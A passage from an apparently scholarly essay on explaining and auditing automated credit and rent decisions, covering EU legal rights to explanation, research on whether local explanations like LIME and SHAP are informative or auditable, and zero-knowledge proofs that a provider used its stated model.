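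The judgment doesn't discuss surrogates, but the words "actually applied" are a greater obstacle because a surrogate is not the procedure that produced the score. A provider who calculates a what-if statement from the equation alone may tell the customer something false about the model. To avoid this, the provider can run the changed case through the model and report the model's prediction. A short equation also omits features that the model may use, whereas the Court wants people to understand which of their personal data the company used. The provider should therefore list all of these data, including any that the equation leaves out.

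Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, it applies even if a human was involved in the decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made entirely by machine.

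It is less clear whether people can already use this right. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) sets out. But an amendment published in July 2026 postponed the main obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, including those that assess creditworthiness, as the law firm Cobalt notes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on its wording it already applies. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules take effect.

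For loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 also entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, and to a review of the assessment and the decision. As adopted, the directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

### Whether what-if answers help people contest a decision

The Court of Justice said that the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. But knowing how to get a better result next time, which researchers call recourse, is different from showing that the last result was wrong. A rejected applicant who learns that 5,000 more in income would have secured the loan has recourse, but no reason yet to think that the lender made a mistake.

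Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations provide too little evidence to overturn a decision. In one of their examples, LIME's equation indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. The applicant finds this absurd and suspects an error. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the applicant is right about how loan size should matter, the coefficient shows only that the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere nearby, and the model could still be right about this applicant.

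Their proof also requires the equation to fit well enough that its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the suspicious term. Suppose the coefficient is 0.02 per thousand euros of loan, and the loans in the neighbourhood have a standard deviation of 5,000 euros. The term then has a standard deviation of 0.10, so the equation's typical error in probability has to be below 0.10. The proof also assumes that the features vary independently, so it does not apply to most equations fitted to real cases, such as BELLA's. In those equations, a coefficient with the wrong sign may only reflect a feature that the equation leaves out.

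Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects more generally that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. The lender can reply that the surrogate is wrong, but not if the applicant can enter a larger loan into the model itself and show that the probability rises.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. The researchers estimate that if 70 of 100 models from the same training process reject an applicant and 30 approve, the chance of a wrong decision is at least 30 percent, unless the lender has good reason to prefer the model it used. The second is relevant information that the model never received, such as earlier drafts from a student accused of cheating. The third is an error in the person's data whose correction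 changes the decision.

A recomputable equation is most useful for finding errors of this third kind, because the worksheet shows the values the provider used. An applicant who earns 35,000 but sees an income of 25,000 on the worksheet can estimate how much the mistake matters. With the earlier equation for the probability of approval, 0.10 + 0.02 × income in thousands, correcting the income raises the total from 0.60 to 0.80. The applicant can then ask the lender to run the model again with the right income. Huang and Grote point out that a what-if statement might not reveal such an error, because it may concern a different feature, and that showing people their records would be simpler.

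Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactual explanations, partly because they want only enough evidence to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" can meet that standard. It is useless for recourse because the applicant can't act on it, but it is strong evidence of discrimination. An equation for recourse should therefore mark features such as age and ethnicity as fixed, whereas someone contesting a decision needs to see how changing those features affects the result.

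Even so, Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations alone are often not enough. Many different changes could have reversed the same decision, and a company can choose to report the least embarrassing one. A rejected applicant might hear that a doctorate would have helped, which is true but irrelevant to a complaint about discrimination. Testing every combination of suspect features quickly requires a large number of tests, but it may be necessary, since a model might reject a white woman and a black man but accept a white man with the same qualifications.

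Both papers recommend letting people choose which changes to test on the model. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, because the answers could reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model. They would also provide case workers to help people decide what to ask. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to such access, although the Court of Justice didn't go that far in CK's case.

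If queries are limited, the equation can help a person choose which ones to make. They can use it to roughly estimate the effects of many changes, then query the model about those that seem likely to reverse the decision. But someone who suspects discrimination should use a query to test the feature they suspect, even if it isn't in the equation.

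## Checking an equation from a provider who is not trusted

Someone who distrusts a provider can still add up the equation's terms, but a match proves little, because the provider can adjust the intercept until the total equals the prediction. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan. An accurate explanation might help the applicant prove discrimination in court, so the bank has an incentive to send a harmless-looking one instead. The applicant has only one prediction to test the equation against.

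### What one explanation reveals about the model

Suppose for a moment that the provider is honest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much a correct explanation adds to the prediction itself. They start from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of all the models that a person considers possible, such as all linear equations or all decision trees. Once the person knows the prediction for the explained case $x_0$, only the models that give this prediction remain. The explanation $\mathcal{E}$ can then narrow the class further:

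$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it restricts what the model could predict for other cases. More exactly, there must be some chance of drawing a random sample of cases on which the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can produce fewer combinations of predictions than those in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. After an uninformative explanation, every combination of predictions that was possible before is still possible, for practically any finite list of other cases.

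An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero except at its thresholds, so learning that the gradient is zero rules out only trees with a threshold exactly at the explained case. Moving that threshold very slightly gives a tree that is still possible and makes the same predictions for all the other cases on the list.

If the person knows that the model is linear, the gradient and the prediction determine it completely. Suppose the predicted rent is 1,095 for a flat of 80 square metres and the slope is 7.5 per square metre. A flat of 70 square metres must then have a predicted rent of 1,020. Günther and colleagues prove that this certainty disappears if the model may deviate from a straight line by even a tiny amount. For example, adding

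$$0.01\,\sin\big(1000\,(\text{area}-80)\big)$$

changes no predicted rent by more than 0.01, but raises the slope at 80 square metres from 7.5 to 17.5. Someone who received this correct slope would calculate 920 for the smaller flat, 100 below the model's prediction.

They prove the same for differentiable functions in general, for those whose slopes have an upper limit, and for polynomials of any degree. The basic idea is to patch any rival model $g$ that agrees with the true model $f$ at the explained case but not elsewhere. For any finite list of other cases, there is almost certainly a small area around the explained case that contains none of them. The patched model matches $f$ close to the explained case, then changes smoothly to $g$ before reaching any case on the list. It has the right prediction and gradient at the explained case but still makes $g$'s predictions for the whole list,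 so the gradient can't rule out those predictions.

The patch fails if the gradient can't change quickly. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative if the slopes are bounded and, for some fixed number $\beta$, the gradients at any two cases differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between them. Gradients near the explained case must then be close to the gradient at that case, which restricts the predictions nearby.

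### Why a fitted equation is not a gradient

Günther and colleagues list LIME among the methods that compute variants of gradients, and say that many of their negative results carry over to any explanation that can be derived from the raw gradient. But an equation fitted to cases spread over a region can't be derived from the slopes at one point, and it is much less sensitive to small wiggles. If two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, and the areas are spread evenly within $r$ of the explained flat, their least-squares slopes differ by at most $1.5\,\varepsilon/r$. With a wiggle of 0.01 and a range of 10 square metres either way, the slopes differ by at most 0.0015. The fitted slope stays at about 7.5, and the equation still gives the right total for the smaller flat.

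Fitting an equation to a model doesn't protect against large deviations in a few cases. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP's contributions, which depend on averages over much of the data, are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can give each case in a finite list its own tiny leaf with any prediction, then adjust its other predictions to keep the averages the same. A least-squares equation with $k$ features also depends on the model only through $k+1$ averages, so the same construction should work for fitted equations, although the paper doesn't prove this.

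Adding an average error to the equation doesn't satisfy the definition either. The paper has a similar result for anchors, which are rules such as "flats above 74 square metres and within 3 km are expensive". For trees of unlimited depth, a rule is informative if it holds without exception, but not if it holds for only 99 percent of the cases it covers, because the exceptions could include every case on the person's list.

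However, this definition counts only conclusions that are certain, and people can often use probable ones. Suppose a provider truthfully reports a typical error of 16 for similar flats. However irregular the model is, at most a quarter of those flats can have an error of 32 or more, because otherwise the mean squared error would exceed 16². A tenant who picks one of these flats at random therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of an error that large. Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability arguments to future research. Their negative results are therefore less damaging than they first appear for a fitted equation whose error is reported truthfully.

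Another possible objection is that real models are not worst cases, and that nobody would train a rent model with a hundred or more wiggles per square metre. Günther and colleagues reply that their results cover whole classes of common models, not just contrived examples, and apply even when the provider has the best intentions. They accept that explanations remain useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. The objection is a good one for developers, who have seen how their own model behaves on thousands of cases. It is weaker for a customer who distrusts the provider, because the provider chose the model and the customer has no reason to assume it is typical.

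Their remedy is for the provider to state a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$ with the explanation, and to guarantee that the gradients at any two cases within that radius differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between them. For the model that predicts a tenth of the squared floor area, the provider could truthfully state a $\delta$ of 0.2 within 20 square metres. Because $\delta$ limits the curvature, a customer can put it into the earlier formula for a tangent's error, which gives an error of at most 10 for a flat 10 square metres larger or smaller. But a dishonest provider can also invent the guarantee, so somebody still has to check it.

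### Customers who pool their explanations

Customers could pool the equations and predictions they have received, and test each equation against other customers' predictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many cases this takes. Pooling the explanations alone would not be enough for the same complex classes. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of them remains uninformative, since a rival model can be patched around each explained case.

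They define a local explanation as a region $R_x$ around the explained case together with a simple classifier $g_x$ that should imitate the model there. The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the two disagree:

$$L(x)=\Pr\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\big]$$

For a numerical prediction, a case could count as a disagreement if the equation misses the black box's prediction by more than a stated tolerance. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality, $\lambda$, as the smallest coverage among the provider's explanations. A provider can always get a local loss of zero by shrinking the region to only the explained case, so a low loss means little unless the region is reasonably large.

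Suppose an auditor tests one equation on 60 random cases from its region, and all of them pass. If 5 percent of the region failed, the chance of 60 passes would be $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6 percent. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. For BELLA's telecom equation, which covers 476 other customers, a rate just under 5 percent would still mean more than 20 failures.

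Finding the 60 cases may be the hard part, because an auditor who can't query the model has to wait for customers who fall in the region. In the benchmark by Radulovic and colleagues, BELLA's explanations cover 32 percent of the Electrical dataset on average, and LIME's cover 0.02 percent. To find 60 customers in the region, the auditor would need about 190 random customers with BELLA's coverage and 300,000 with LIME's.

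Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg want to audit a provider's explanations as a whole. The auditor sets a threshold $\gamma$ and estimates the share of explanations whose local loss reaches it. They prefer this to the average loss, which can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. Their auditing procedure splits the cases into two groups and uses one group to test the explanations of the other. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it needs at most about

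$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\varepsilon_2$ is the permitted error in the estimated share and $\varepsilon_1$ is the permitted relative error in the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, the auditor doesn't mind how losses between 5 and 15 percent are classified, and the estimated share may be off by 10 percentage points. For 95 percent confidence, the procedure then audits about 33,000 explanations and needs about 2,100 test cases in each region. With a coverage of 32 percent, that takes roughly 6,500 further cases. With 0.02 percent, it takes more than 10 million.

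A cleverer auditor might manage with fewer, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove a lower bound. For every auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the auditor receives no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

cases. Here $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the two tolerances, both of which must be below 1/48, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the requirement is almost inversely proportional to the locality, as in the upper bound. The result holds for nearly any distribution of cases, and even for explanations as simple as "everyone in this box gets a yes".

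When regions are small, the auditor has too few test cases in each one to judge the explanations. Suppose that in one situation every explanation fails for 10 percent of its region, and in a second situation half of the explanations fail for 20 percent and the rest never fail. With one test case per region, 10 percent of the tests fail in both situations, so the auditor can't tell them apart. Yet if the threshold is 15 percent, no explanation reaches it in the first situation and half of them do in the second. Two test cases per region would help a little, since both would fail 1 percent of the time in the first situation and 2 percent in the second. The proof constructs pairs of situations that look identical until some region contains many test cases, which rarely happens if the regions are small.

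The lower bound describes how the number of cases needed grows, but it is weak as an actual count. With tolerances of 0.02 and a locality of 0.02 percent, the constants in the proof guarantee failure only for checks that use up to about 25 cases.

It also doesn't apply to the average failure rate, which is much easier to estimate because any customer's case can fall in any other customer's region. Among 550 people, there are about 302,000 ways to pair one person's equation with another person's case. If each region covers 0.02 percent of cases, about 60 of these pairs will allow a test. A consumer group could therefore find out that a provider's equations are generally bad, although equations with larger regions would count for more in the result. The group couldn't tell a particular member whether their own equation was sound. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users are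 "never in the position to audit explanations", which goes further than their theorems.

### Why regions can be small

When there are many features, a linear explanation may be accurate only in a tiny region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with all cases on three nested spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation in a ball-shaped region either fails for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all cases, where $d$ is the number of features. With 10 features, the coverage limit is one case in 19,683, so finding 60 cases in the region takes about 1.2 million random cases. With 20 features, it takes about 70 billion.

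The spheres show that small regions are sometimes unavoidable, but real data may allow larger ones. On the dataset with 81 features, BELLA's equations covered 53 percent of the cases, though many of those cases might fail a strict tolerance.

Even honest providers have a commercial reason to keep regions small. Competitors can copy a model by sending it many queries and training their own model on the answers, and explanations make this easier. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a method that gives true reasons while revealing as little as possible. If a model rejects everyone with an income below 5,000, the company can tell a 19-year-old applicant that it rejects people aged 20 or under with an income below 5,000. This explanation is true, but it applies to fewer people, so fewer people can check it.

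### Queries, published regions and regulators

A person who knows the region and can query the model can make up 60 cases inside the region instead of finding real ones. The test then takes 60 queries whether the region covers 32 percent of customers or 0.02 percent. The cases have to be realistic, since a mismatch between the equation and the model on an impossible customer proves little.

The person can do this only if the provider has published the region. Otherwise the provider can dismiss any bad result by saying the case wasn't similar enough. The provider should also publish an error bound, for example that the total is within 40 of the prediction for every flat within 15 square metres and 1 km of the explained one. A single flat in that range with an error of 50 then refutes the claim. A true claim of this kind is also informative in Günther and colleagues' sense, because it has no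 exceptions.

Checking a claim that allows exceptions takes more queries than checking one that does not. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider a provider who states the share of a region where an explanation holds. By their formula, an auditor needs about 740 cases to estimate this share to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, compared with 60 to test a claim of no exceptions at the same level.

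They also point out that an auditor may not need the explanation. To find out whether a model uses a person's sex, the auditor can send pairs of cases that differ only in sex and see whether the prediction changes. If it changes for at least 5 percent of pairs, testing 60 random pairs will reveal this with 95 percent probability. When a provider is likely to lie, they recommend this direct test over checking the explanations. Truthful explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries, however. In their experiments with decision trees, random testing took between 9 and 905 queries on average to find out that the model used a feature. An auditor who also saw the path that each case took through the tree needed between 2 and 54.

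If a provider answers every query with a different model from the one that makes the decisions, queries alone can't reveal this. Customers can partly guard against it by submitting their own earlier cases and comparing the answers with the decisions they received. *XAudit* suggests giving the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

A regulator with full access could run thousands of test cases without the provider knowing which ones. It could also repeat the fit or, for a ReLU network, calculate the exact local equation from the weights. It might even be able to verify a guarantee about how fast the gradient changes, which no finite number of queries can do. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a more powerful auditor as the only solution, but leave open what kind of access it would need. The regulator would also have to check that the model it inspects is the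 one the provider uses for customers.

### Proving that the provider followed the stated method

The ExpProof system lets a provider prove which model it used while keeping the model secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the provider can't later substitute other weights that match it. For each customer, the provider returns a prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows the customer, without disclosing the weights, that the provider calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model.

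LIME draws its perturbed cases at random, so a dishonest provider could try many samples and send the most convenient explanation. To prevent this, the provider commits to a random number in advance and the customer sends another. The sum of the two determines the sample, so neither side can choose it. The system also saves computation by not repeating the Lasso fit inside the proof. Instead, the provider supplies the coefficients and evidence of a lower bound on the quantity that the Lasso minimises, and the proof shows that the coefficients come close to that bound.

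Yadav, Laufer and colleagues tested the system on three datasets of personal and credit data, with 300 perturbed cases per explanation. For neural networks, producing a proof with standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. The provider therefore does most of the work, whereas a group of customers would have to collect cases for months. But the neural networks tested had only two layers of 16 neurons, and the random forests had five or six trees. Proofs for larger models would presumably take longer to produce, since they have to cover the model's output for every perturbed case.

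A customer couldn't have recomputed a prediction from the explanations in these tests. The algorithm fits a Lasso without a separate intercept and returns only the five largest coefficients, so the total would omit the smaller terms, and the Lasso's shrinkage would distort it. To make that recomputation possible, the provider would have to refit the equation to the selected features, with an intercept, and prove that step too.

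A valid proof also doesn't show that the equation is accurate. If LIME's surrogate fits the model badly, the provider can still prove that it calculated the surrogate correctly. The proof already covers the model's outputs for the perturbed cases, so it could probably be extended to cover the equation's average error on them. The average error on real customers would be more useful, but the provider would also have to commit to test records that it hadn't chosen to make the equation look accurate.

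A proof also does not rule out a manipulated model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a discriminatory model for which both methods give harmless-looking explanations. ExpProof would certify such an explanation, because the provider would have followed the method correctly. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues say that preventing this requires another proof, of how the provider trained the model, which they leave to other work. Until that is practical, an applicant who suspects discrimination may learn more by requesting proven predictions for two realistic cases that differ only in the suspected feature. The commitment would at least force the provider to use the same model for both.
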